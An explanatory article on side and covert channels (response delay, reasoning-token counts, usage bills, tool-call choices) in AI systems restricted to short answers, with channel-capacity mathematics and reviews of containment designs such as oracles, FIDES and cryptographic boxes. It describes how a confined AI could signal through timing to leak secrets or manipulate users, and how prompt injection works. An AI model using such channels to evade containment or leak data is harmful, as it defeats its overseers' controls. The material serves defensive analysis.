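# Timing, latency and resource-use side channels in AI systems with restricted outputs

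## What can leak besides the answer?

A restricted output is one that a system's designers limit to a small set of values, such as yes or no, a label or a form with fixed fields. Designers restrict an AI system's outputs so that it can work with confidential or dangerous material while passing on very little of it. The restriction covers only the answer. Running the system also takes time, uses computing power and leaves records, and people outside the system can often see some of this. Computer scientists have studied such leaks since the early 1970s, and most of the terms they developed for shared mainframes still apply to language models.

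Consider a language model that reads confidential personnel files. A manager may ask it questions about a file but may not see the file, and the model may reply only "yes" or "no". Each reply carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. But the manager, or somebody else, may also see:

- the delay between the question and the answer;
- the number of tokens the model used, a token being the unit of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes;
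- the size of the messages that cross the network;
- errors, such as a reply that the server cut short;
- tool calls, which are a model's requests to outside software, for instance to run a search or open a file;
- the bill.

Each of these is an observable: something about a run that an outsider can see besides the permitted answer.

The token count can be large even when the answer is tiny. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. OpenAI hides this text from its customers but bills them for it and reports its exact length with every response. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, shows a sample record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning. OpenAI puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, with fewer for simpler tasks, so the count depends on what the model had to work through. Customers can't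 switch reasoning off in its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which reject requests that try. Even a one-word answer from these models therefore comes with a reasoning token count. If that count could take any of ten thousand values, it could carry up to about 13 bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no answer. Only measurement can establish how much a given secret changes the count.

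Errors can also leak information. A customer can cap the tokens a response may use. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the server charges the customer and returns a response marked "incomplete", with no answer, which gives a system with two permitted replies a third possible output.

### Side channels and covert channels

In the *Side Channels* chapter of his security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) distinguishes side channels, where information leaks by accident through a medium that nobody designed for communication, from covert channels, where someone leaks it deliberately.

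One of his memories illustrates both. In 1972 he learned to program on an IBM 1401 in Glasgow. A radio in the machine room, tuned to the computer's clock frequency, gave off a loud whistle that varied with the data being processed, and some people used it to debug their programs. A schoolmate then wrote subroutines of different lengths and called them in sequence to make the computer play a tune. The whistle was a side channel, while the tune used the same radio waves but had a sender, in this case a harmless one, who chose the notes.

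Anderson also gives the example of a voting machine, whose output is restricted in the strictest sense because a voter's choice is one item from a short list. In 2006 a Dutch group opposed to electronic voting showed that it could eavesdrop from tens of metres away on the machine that collected 90% of the country's ballots. The machine's unintended radio emissions revealed the voter's choice.

An accidental leak carries whatever information a system's ordinary work happens to put into an observable. A deliberate sender can choose signals that are easy to tell apart, so the most it could send through the same observable is at least as much as leaks by accident. Measuring an accidental leak in an AI system therefore doesn't show the most that the observable could carry.

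Leaks also differ in how the information travels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the official definitions of the time. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another process reads it. In a timing channel, one process changes its own use of a shared resource to change the response time that another process experiences.

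His example of a storage channel uses the fact that the Unix operating system won't remove a directory that still has files in it. A process with access to secrets puts a file into a directory or takes it out. A process without such access then tries to remove the directory, and the success or failure of the attempt shows whether the directory was empty. This transmits one bit, which no other user can garble. In his example of a timing channel, two processes take turns on a processor. One varies how much of its turn it uses, and the other measures how long it has to wait. Other programs running on the machine can disturb this signal, which makes the channel noisy.

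Gligor distinguished storage channels from timing channels only for consistency with the official criteria, and wrote that in theory they don't differ fundamentally. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if a clock that both sender and receiver can read replaces the stored variable that keeps them in step. The distinction is similarly blurred in a language model's response. The token count is a stored field that anyone with the record can read, while the delay is a timing signal, yet both depend on the length of the same hidden text. If an operator deletes the field but leaves the delay unchanged, the delay still gives a less exact indication of that length.

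### Who can observe

What leaks depends largely on who is looking. A customer who calls a model directly sees the most. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) lists what such a customer can see: the time, content and usage fields of each piece of output, the status codes and headers, and the billing records. An end user behind a company's own form may see only the answer and the delay, if the company strips out the rest.

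Encryption hides the text of a message from an eavesdropper on the network, but it does not by itself hide the message's size or when it passed. A covert channel can exploit this without breaking the encryption. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013), a review of forty years of work on such leaks, describes JitterBug, a keystroke logger that slightly shifts when a keyboard passes keystrokes to the computer. Whenever the user has an interactive connection open, someone monitoring the network traffic can recover the logged data from those shifts.

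Another customer of the same server can learn about a conversation only from the timing of their own requests, because they never receive any part of it, even in encrypted form. That timing changes with the work the server is doing or has recently done for others. The attacker Sun and Xiao study sends requests that each return a single token and infers from their timing whether somebody else recently sent a particular text. Shortening everybody's output would not help against this attacker, who does not use the output.

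When a model browses the web on a user's behalf, the operators of the sites it visits can observe its actions. In *AgentTell* (2026), a user gives a browsing agent a two-step task that spans two sites in one session, and the operator of the second site sees which actions the agent takes there. Some of the available actions each match one possible secret from the first site, so taking one can reveal the secret, while others would complete the task without using any secret. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes an agent's next search or page visit as depending partly on what it has read on the web and partly on private context: the user's queries, the conversation so far, and the agent's memory of earlier tasks. A website may therefore learn about a single query, or about interests and preferences that have built up over many. The operator would see the agent's visits even if its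 final report to the user were only "yes".

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the difficulty. It describes a customer who gives data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else. The customer can already stop the service from reading unrelated files. But the service must read the data it processes, and its owner may want a copy.

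Lampson saw two ways the service could harm the customer. It might do its job badly, which at least leaves the customer with the wrong results as evidence. Or it might leak the customer's data to the service's owner, which the customer generally cannot detect. The confinement problem is to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the data. The program need not keep working under confinement, and an operator may well trap it when it tries to escape.

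He listed the leaks he could think of, numbering them from zero:

0. The service remembers the data and returns it when its owner next calls.
1. It writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
2. It creates a temporary file and gives the owner access, and the owner reads the file before it disappears.
3. It sends a message to a process that the owner controls.
4. It encodes the data in the bill, of which the owner must get a copy.
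5. It opens and closes files that the owner can also try to open. Since the system will not let one program write a file while another reads it, the owner's attempts succeed or fail accordingly, and a file comes to work as a shared yes-or-no variable.
6. It varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it moves data in and out of memory, and another program picks this up from the performance of the whole system.

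Lampson counted six examples, while Crowell and colleagues count seven because they include the service's memory. Lampson credited the examples about file locks and system performance to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

The bill is an unusual channel because everyone agrees the owner should have it. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's form would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take far-reaching measures. If the owner pays for the resources the service consumes, the running time also gives the owner information, and the remedy is for the customer to pay instead.

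System load is at the other extreme, because nobody intends it to convey information. Other programs disturb it, so the channel is noisy and perhaps very slow. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, information will still get through reliably however small the service's effect on performance, as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson sorted the leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the system. He used "covert" more narrowly than people do now. Crowell and colleagues trace the change to Richard Kemmerer, who counted as covert any channel that uses things not meant to hold data, such as file locks and device-busy flags. His definition therefore included many storage channels. The bill is not a hidden path under either usage, so an auditor who searches an AI system only for hidden paths could miss a usage figure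 that the provider publishes in its documentation.

Lampson proposed a series of rules for confining a program, each fixing a defect in the one before. He assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls. Under that assumption, total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program, is enough to prevent leaks. This rule is impractical because almost any useful program calls the operating system, and even implicit calls, such as those that occur when programs take turns on the processor, can leak information.

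The next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. The operating system (Lampson's "supervisor") cannot run confined, so the customer has to trust it not to leak or help others leak. That trust is reasonable only if the operating system's designers list every channel and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would ever find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his own list only as sufficient for a plausibility argument.

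Lampson proposed masking for the bill and the system load, which requires the caller to determine everything that the confined program feeds into those channels. Crowell and colleagues paraphrase this as the caller being able to *distinguish* those inputs, which is a weaker requirement. Lampson's example from industrial purchasing shows that he meant *determine*. The vendor publishes specifications from which the customer can work out the price, the customer issues a purchase order for that amount, and the vendor may refuse the job. The price is fixed before the work starts, so the work cannot alter it.

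System load needs one more rule, called enforcement, because a customer can specify how a program should load the machine but cannot make it comply. Under this rule, the supervisor must make the load match the specification, which may mean slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Steven Lipner, whose later work Crowell and colleagues summarise, described a complete solution for time in which every process would run on a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. The problem, he noted, is that users have a sense of real time from outside the system.

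Lampson conceded that enforcement could be demanding. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding alternative: bound the capacity of the covert channels, which is the highest rate at which they can carry information reliably. The note gives no method for calculating that rate. Later researchers supplied one, and much of the practical work on covert channels since then has taken this approach.

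Usage reports are a close modern equivalent of Lampson's bill. OpenAI offers organisations a report of the total input tokens, output tokens and requests in each period, which they can break down by API key, the credential that identifies a program to the server. Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* breaks its counts down by key, workspace and model, and separates newly processed text from text the server had stored earlier. These reports are legitimate channels in Lampson's sense, and their numbers depend on what the model did. Totals over a busy day obscure the counts for any single request, but if a period contains only one request, the report gives that request's exact counts.

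Lampson's bill went to the owner of the service, from whom the customer wanted to keep the data, whereas a token report goes to whoever holds the account. If the account holder owns the personnel files, the report reveals nothing new. If the account belongs to the manager's department, which should learn only "yes" or "no", the report leaks information as Lampson's bill did. A cap on tokens does not amount to masking, because it sets only the maximum charge, and the model's token use can still vary below it.

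### Where a language model's delay comes from

System load and running time were vague quantities in 1973, but for a language model they have a fairly simple structure. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, computes intermediate results for every token in it and produces the first token of the reply. In the second, called decoding, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each step drawing on everything before it.

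Each stage has its own measure of delay. The time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the request to receiving the first token, and consists mostly of waiting in a queue and processing the prompt. The inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap between one token and the next. For a reply of $N$ tokens, the total delay is

$$T = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i .$$

A reply of $N$ tokens has $N-1$ gaps between tokens. If the gaps average $g$ seconds, the total time is TTFT plus $(N-1)g$, which increases linearly with the length of the reply. This is because each further token requires one more pass through the model, and the passes happen one after another.

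If the first token takes half a second and later tokens arrive 20 milliseconds apart (round numbers chosen only for illustration), a reply of 100 tokens takes about 2.5 seconds and one of 1,000 tokens about 20.5. An observer who knows the typical gap can estimate a reply's length from its total time. If the time to first token is uncertain by half a second, the estimate will be off by up to 25 tokens. At that precision, the observer can detect a difference of several hundred tokens in a single observation, but not a difference of ten.

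When a server streams a reply, sending each piece as the model produces it, an observer can see the gaps between pieces as well as the total time. A restricted answer usually arrives in one piece, so the observer sees only the total, which still includes any hidden reasoning. At 20 milliseconds each, the 1,024 reasoning tokens in OpenAI's sample record would add about 20 seconds to the wait, whether the visible answer was an essay or the word "no". In an agent's run, the time its tools take to respond adds further delays between stretches of text.

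The time a reply takes is not exactly proportional to its length. Sun and Xiao explain that mainstream servers work in steps, each of which advances a batch of requests from different customers. The duration of a step depends on how many requests and tokens it includes and how much text each request already carries, so the gaps in one customer's reply vary with other customers' work. This variation makes it harder to estimate the reply's length, but it also gives an observer information about the other customers' activity. Fraser and Lampson were referring to the same effect when they wrote about system load.

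If a model does no reasoning and answers with a single token, $N$ is 1, the sum disappears and the delay is just the time to first token. That time still depends on the length of the prompt, so if the server puts the confidential file into the prompt, a longer file increases the delay.

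## How are AI outputs restricted, and what goes uncounted?

A short list of permitted answers limits how much confidential data can leak. It also protects whoever reads the answers from manipulation, because it leaves little room for a persuasive argument or a malicious instruction.

Restricting a system to a list of $n$ answers limits each reply to $\log_2 n$ bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice among eight labels 3 bits, and a choice among 1,024 labels 10 bits. On a form, the bits of the fields add up, so two yes-or-no boxes and one choice out of four make 4 bits. A free-text field would add far more than the rest of the form combined. Counting an error message as a third output raises a yes-or-no system's limit from 1 bit to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6. Bits also add up over repeated questions, so a thief would need at least 128 yes-or-no answers to steal a random 128-bit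 encryption key.

These figures are maximums. A yes-or-no reply carries only about 0.08 bits on average if the reader was already 99% sure that the answer would be "no". The figures also don't measure harm. One bit is enough to reveal that a company is investigating an employee, or to release a payment that somebody has made conditional on it.

### Oracles and safe questions

Researchers worried about superintelligent AI proposed restricted outputs well before companies sold language models that fill in forms. They call an AI that may only answer questions an oracle. Such a system might still act to gain more control over the world by manipulating its users through its answers. The low-bandwidth oracle, a design from 2017, may only choose its answer from a limited set of permissible ones, so it cannot compose an argument for its own release. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on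 the oracle having good goals, only on every permissible answer being safe for users to read.

The design requires each question to be a separate episode, so that the oracle has no stake in what happens afterwards. Using several oracles to answer one question also requires care. Suppose an answer needs ten bits and each of two oracles may supply five. If users can check the first half before asking for the second, they can run one oracle, reward it and shut it down before moving on to the other. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message. The best questions therefore break into small parts that users can verify one at a time.

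That example counts the bits in all the replies, but it assumes that the user receives only the choice from the list. An oracle that could also influence when its answer arrived could send more messages than the list contains. This may not matter much for manipulation, since a user who isn't looking for a message in the delay is unlikely to be persuaded by one. It matters more for data theft, because the person who wants the data would be checking the delay for a message.

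An earlier proposal, *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), restricted the questions as well. Its protocol for communicating with a confined AI allows only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI's help. In one example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each equally likely to work and each needing three years of development, and the AI picks which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, and a wrong answer would delay the cure by at most three years. But few valuable questions have two equally likely answers that people could also find for themselves, and users who came to depend on the answers would be tempted to loosen the rules gradually.

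In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) graded containment measures by how much they burden researchers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Heavy containment uses measures backed by strong theoretical reasons to think a superintelligence could not get round them. One of their examples is limiting the AI's output to a small number of yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled before anyone sees them. They expected that researchers in a competitive race would find heavy containment too expensive. They left open how much information people could exchange with an AI confined at maximum security.

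Babcock and colleagues considered more than the answer itself. They warned that an AI might send messages by adjusting its computation to shape a graph of its power use, or by hiding them in images, and they presumed that other routes existed. They did not name response time, although Lampson had described running time as a leak in 1973. Commenters on a 2010 blog post about encryption, discussed below, did argue about response time.

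### FIDES and the capacity of types

The same counting appears in FIDES, a system for everyday AI agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built it at Microsoft to resist prompt injection, and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger.

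FIDES uses information-flow control to restrict an agent's tool calls. It labels data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text drawn from both. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy and blocks the call if they conflict, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

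An agent that relied on labels alone would soon be unable to act, because once its planner (the model that chooses the next tool call) has read an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs information about the contents, it sends an isolated model a question and a schema that describes the form the answer must take. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by letting the isolated model produce only tokens that fit it.

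Suppose the isolated model checks whether an email requests a meeting, and the planner's schema permits only true or false. A malicious email may cause the isolated model to return the wrong answer, but it can't pass a sentence of instructions to the planner.

The answer's type becomes part of its label, and FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean (true or false) ranks lowest, followed by an enumeration (a choice from a fixed list) and then a free string, which has no limit. A policy can let a Boolean from an untrusted email affect an important action but refuse a string from the same email, because the Boolean limits the email's influence to one bit.

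When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the higher-ranking type, so ten Booleans together still have the type Boolean, though they could carry ten bits. A designer who cares about the total number of bits would have to count or limit the questions separately.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. With appropriate policies, it stopped every attack. With the same policies enforced, it completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner, including FIDES, so isolating the untrusted text was not enough by itself.

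### What the FIDES guarantee covers

The confidentiality guarantee behind these results is called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent and write down everything it did to the stored data as a single function $g$. Now apply the same $g$ to two stores, $d_1$ and $d_2$, whose public contents match but whose secrets may differ. Explicit secrecy requires the public contents to match afterwards as well:

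$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

where $=_L$ means "equal in everything an outsider may read". A run that copied a secret into a public file would fail, because the two public files would then differ.

The test holds the agent's steps constant and varies only the secrets, so it misses any information revealed by the agent's choice of steps. If the agent searches the web when a file contains one thing and sends a message when it contains another, both runs can pass the test, yet an onlooker who sees which action the agent took can tell which of the two the file contained. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information. They also exclude timing and the length of network packets from their model. A stricter property, non-interference, would cover the choice of steps too, but they judged it impractical because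 the agent could hardly ever use a tool that writes public data after one that might have read a secret.

They also assume that the adversary can't directly observe the model's queries and replies. That assumption fits an attacker who plants an email and waits for a tool call, but not a customer who reads token counts or an eavesdropper who times the traffic. Suppose the isolated model reasons for 200 tokens about one email and 2,000 about another, then returns "true" for both. At 20 milliseconds a token, the second reply takes 36 seconds longer, a difference that the schema's one-bit limit doesn't count.

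Stricter designs have since used FIDES as a point of comparison. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, object that its planner keeps making decisions between tool calls, when it may already have seen untrusted results. In their system, the planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs, and a simple program then carries it out without adding, removing or reordering steps. The labels track branches as well as data, which covers much of what explicit secrecy leaves out. A step that runs only when a confidential condition holds gets that condition's label.

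SPA cut the attackers' success rate to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on an extended version in which agents carry information from one request to the next. But the labels also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking, from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended one, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels below the trusted computing base, the components that the system's security relies on to work correctly. Their plan specifies which steps may happen and in what order, but not how long each one takes.

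### Cryptographic boxes

In the blog post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) pointed out that even an AI with no output channel must run on a computer, which gives off heat and radiation. He proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data that stays encrypted. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such encryption is possible if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. A program's code is also data, so an operator can encrypt the AI itself. The computer then works on what look like random numbers, which reveal nothing about the program except its length.

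The AI leaves its output encrypted, and after a set time the operator destroys the AI. A checking program tests the encrypted output, and the operator decrypts a single bit that shows whether it passed before decrypting anything more. Christiano's main example asked the AI for a provably friendly successor, and several commenters doubted that anyone could write the test. His more modest example was a problem with one correct answer that a program can check. In that case, the AI controls only whether it supplies the answer, which is one bit. If $k$ different answers would pass, it can also choose among them, for a total of $\log_2(k+1)$ bits. Christiano granted that this choice gives the AI some influence.

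In the comments, one reader objected that the AI might signal by pausing its computation. Christiano replied that an encrypted computation cannot be given a way to pause, and that the operations the computer performs don't depend on what the AI is thinking. The computer can't determine whether a condition is true, so it has to do the same work either way. Another reader worked out that hiding which memory location a program is using requires every instruction to involve all of them, which would slow a program with 500 megabytes of memory by a factor of at least 500 million. Christiano thought the slowdown would be much smaller with other programming languages, but agreed that guaranteeing the operations don't depend on the AI's thinking makes encrypted computation slow.

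A language model in such a box could not stop at the end of its reply, because the computer running it couldn't recognise the token that marks the end. The operator would have to choose a number of tokens beforehand and always run the model for that many, so the delay would reveal the operator's choice but nothing about the secret.

The guarantee does not cover the computer that holds the decryption key. Christiano warned in the post that calculations with the key might leak it through radiation. He later commented that he still thinks the cryptography is fine but no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

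In 2026 another commenter proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s. It spreads the work over several computers, none of which can learn the secret alone, and it needs no unproven assumption about hard problems. In a simple version the owner hides a secret number $s$ in a random line,

$$f(x) = s + rx,$$

where $r$ is random, and gives three computers one point each: $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. (Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, so that every value of $r$ can be equally likely.) A single point is consistent with every possible $s$, but any two points determine the line.

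To add two secrets, each computer adds its own two points, and the results lie on a line that hides the sum. Multiplying the points gives a parabola, so the computers must exchange messages to get back to a line. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any program. In one demonstration, a simple grid simulation ran about three times slower than it did without protection, whereas homomorphic encryption typically slows a program down a thousandfold or more. But any two of the computers could rebuild the secret together, so their operators must keep them from pooling their points and must also prevent one machine from picking up another's points through a side channel.

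The computers learn how large the input is and how many steps to run. The owner can disguise both by padding the input, setting a generous number of steps in advance, and having the program hold its answer until the last step. This applies Lampson's masking rule to running time, since the caller decides beforehand what an observer will see.

The difference between these designs can be put as a sum. Suppose that the list has $n$ permitted answers and that an observer can reliably tell $m$ different delays apart. One run can then convey up to

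$$\log_2 n + \log_2 m$$

bits. With a yes-or-no answer and eight distinguishable delays, that is 4 bits, of which a schema accounts for one. A cryptographic box that always runs the same number of steps brings $m$ down to 1, provided that the machine's speed doesn't depend on the secret. An oracle's list and a FIDES type limit only $n$, and leave $m$ to depend on the model, the server and the precision of the observer's clock.

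## How is the capacity of a timing channel calculated?

Adding $\log_2 m$ bits for $m$ distinguishable delays gives only a rough figure. It assumes that the observer never mistakes one delay for another, and it ignores how long the delays last, although an observer learns less per day when each signal takes longer. Information theory, founded by *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), deals with both problems. The paper's main examples are telegraphs and teletype machines, but its mathematics applies to any quantity that depends on another.

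### Entropy and mutual information

Let $X$ be a secret that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

The term $-\log_2 p(x)$ measures how surprising a value is. A value with probability one half has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability one quarter has 2 bits, and a value that is certain has none. Entropy is the average surprise, which measures how uncertain someone is before learning the value.

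In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. Writing the letters as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no code can use fewer. If the four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities. For $n$ possibilities the maximum is $\log_2 n$, which is the figure given by simply counting the permitted answers.

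Now suppose an observer sees $Y$, such as a delay. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the secret that remains afterwards:

$$H(X\mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(x\mid y).$$

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

The mutual information is zero if the delay is independent of the secret, and $H(X)$ if the delay always reveals the secret. It also equals $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, which is often easier to calculate because $H(Y\mid X)$ is the randomness left in the delay once the secret is fixed.

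Shannon illustrated the effect of errors with a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. The receiver is only 99% sure of each digit, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit, or 81 bits a second. If the noise were so bad that the received digits had no connection with the sent ones, half of them would still match by chance, but the line would deliver no information.

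### Capacity per use

Mutual information depends on the noise and also on how often each input occurs. A deliberate sender can choose those frequencies, so the capacity of a channel, in bits per use, is the largest value that any choice of frequencies can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below $C$ with as few errors as desired, and that nobody can do so above $C$. A good code makes errors rarer without the ever-increasing repetition that would drive the rate to zero. His proof shows that the average error over a large collection of random codes is tiny, so at least one of them must be good, but it doesn't identify a practical one. The proof also relies on long messages, because the noise averages out only over many uses of the channel.

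When a leak is accidental, nobody chooses the inputs, so the average leak is the mutual information between the secrets and the timings, calculated using the frequencies at which the secrets occur. The capacity is an upper bound on this average.

### Information per unit of time

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, added mixed channels, in which both the response and its timing vary, as a third kind alongside storage and timing channels. A model that answers "yes" or "no" after a variable delay is a mixed channel.

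For a storage channel whose responses all take the same time, converting bits per use into bits per second only requires dividing by that time. With a timing or mixed channel, the sender's choice of signal affects both the information and the wait. Allowing longer and longer delays would push the bits per use up without limit, while each use took longer. Moskowitz and Kang therefore give the capacity per unit of time, or tick, as

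$$C_t = \max_{p(x)} \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)},$$

where $E(T)$ is the average time that a signal takes. The maximum applies to the whole fraction, because the frequencies that convey the most per use are generally not the ones that convey the most per tick. (They also objected to the official habit of calling capacity "bandwidth", which is a different property of a radio or telephone signal.)

The standard example has two signals, one lasting 1 tick and the other 2 ticks, with no noise. Shannon's method is to count the possible messages. A message lasting $t$ ticks ends either with a short signal, preceded by a message of $t-1$ ticks, or with a long one, preceded by a message of $t-2$ ticks. The number of messages therefore satisfies

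$$N(t) = N(t-1) + N(t-2),$$

which produces the Fibonacci numbers: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. There are 89 messages of exactly 10 ticks, enough for about 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bits per tick. Over long times $N(t)$ grows like $2^{Ct}$, and putting that into the equation and dividing by $2^{Ct}$ gives

$$2^{-C} + 2^{-2C} = 1.$$

With $z = 2^{-C}$, this becomes $z + z^2 = 1$, whose positive solution is $z = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. So $C = -\log_2 0.618 \approx 0.69$ bits per tick.

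Dividing the bits conveyed per use by the average time per use gives the same answer. If the sender uses the two signals equally often, each use conveys 1 bit and takes 1.5 ticks on average, for a rate of 0.67 bits per tick. If the sender uses the short signal 61.8% of the time, each use conveys 0.96 bits but takes 1.38 ticks on average, so the rate rises to 0.69 bits per tick.

Adding a third signal of 3 ticks raises the capacity to 0.88 bits per tick. Allowing signals of any whole number of ticks raises it to exactly 1, since the receiver learns at each tick only whether a signal has ended.

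Suppose a language model reasons for either 1,000 or 2,000 tokens before each "yes", at 20 milliseconds a token, and the next question follows at once. A tick is then 20 seconds, and the delays could carry about 2 bits a minute.

The sender's gain from favouring the short signal depends on how far apart the durations are. With signals of 1 and 10 ticks, using both equally often conveys 0.18 bits per tick, while the capacity is 0.26. An analyst who assumed equal use would underestimate the capacity by about 30%.

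Gligor's guide for the National Computer Security Center compares two methods of calculating capacity. The more exact one, by Jonathan Millen, allows the duration of a signal to depend on the signal before it. Gligor applied it to a covert channel in a version of Unix, in which the sender fills a system table of files in use and the receiver tries to open a file to see whether the table is full. Signalling "full" takes longer when the table was not already full. The four possible steps from one signal to the next took between 18 and 30 milliseconds, and Millen's method gave a capacity of 47.63 bits a second. A simpler formula, which averages the four times and assumes equal numbers of zeros and ones, gave 47.28. The figures are close because three of the four durations are nearly equal. Gligor warned that the methods can give very different results once an operator has slowed down some of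 the steps but not others.

### What noise does to the capacity

Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, added noise to the two-signal example. Their main scenario is a version of Gligor's shared processor. The receiver's job takes 1 tick if the sender submits no job, and 2 ticks if it does. An innocent third process may also submit a job, which stretches a 1-tick signal into a 2-tick one. Nothing can shorten a 2-tick signal, so the receiver can trust a 1-tick delay but can't be sure that a 2-tick delay came from the sender.

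If each short signal is stretched with probability $q$, and $p = 1-q$, their result for this channel is $C_t = \log_2 w$, where $w$ is the positive solution of

$$w^{-2} + p\,q^{q/p}\,w^{-1} = 1.$$

Without noise, the factor $p\,q^{q/p}$ equals 1 and the equation is the same as before. With noise the results are:

| Share of short signals stretched | Capacity (bits per tick) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
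| 10% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.18 |

Stretching one short signal in ten reduces the capacity by 29%, far more than the error rate. Each use conveys 0.74 bits instead of 0.96, because the receiver can't tell whether a long delay was sent as a long signal or a short one. The average wait also rises from 1.38 to 1.50 ticks.

The capacity reaches zero only when every short signal is stretched, which supports Lampson's remark that information will get through as long as the sender has some effect on what the receiver sees. The NCSC guide says that other processes can reduce the capacity by up to about 75% on some systems. It still tells analysts to calculate the maximum as if only the sender and receiver were on the machine, since the sender and receiver might wait until other processes are inactive.

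### Bits through queues

Requests to a busy server wait in a queue, which garbles their timing in a particular way. Suppose that one request arrives at a time, that the server handles them in order, and that the observer sees when each one leaves. If request $n$ arrives at $a_n$ and takes $s_n$ to process, it leaves at

$$d_n = \max(a_n, d_{n-1}) + s_n.$$

When two requests arrive ten seconds apart and each takes about two seconds to process, the gap between them is preserved with some distortion. When they arrive one second apart, the second has to wait for the first, so the gap between their departures equals the second one's processing time and no longer reflects the original gap.

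In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated how much information can still get through if the sender controls the arrival times. Their best-known result is for exponential service times, where a job's chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has already run. The capacity is then $1/e$ nats per average service time. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits per average service time. If that time is 20 seconds, the timing could carry about 1.6 bits a minute.

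The figure comes from a trade-off. If the server completes $\mu$ jobs a second when busy, and requests arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a second, the capacity is

$$C(\lambda) = \lambda\log_2\frac{\mu}{\lambda}$$

bits a second. At a low arrival rate there are few events to carry information, and at a rate close to $\mu$ the queue hardly ever empties, so the departures reflect little except processing times. The best arrival rate is $\mu/e$, which keeps the server busy about 37% of the time.

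Anantharam and Verdú also proved that exponential service times give the lowest capacity for a given average. A server that always took the same time would add no noise, so a sender and receiver with perfect clocks could exchange any amount of information. In this model, no distribution of service times can bring the capacity below 0.53 bits per average service time. Lowering the capacity further requires a slower server or some limit on when the sender may submit requests.

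Timing can carry information in addition to what the requests contain. In a 1994 conference abstract with the same title, Anantharam and Verdú considered a queue whose packets each hold one bit and whose server handles $\mu$ packets a second. Such a link can carry more than $\mu$ bits a second, because the sender can also put information into the arrival times.

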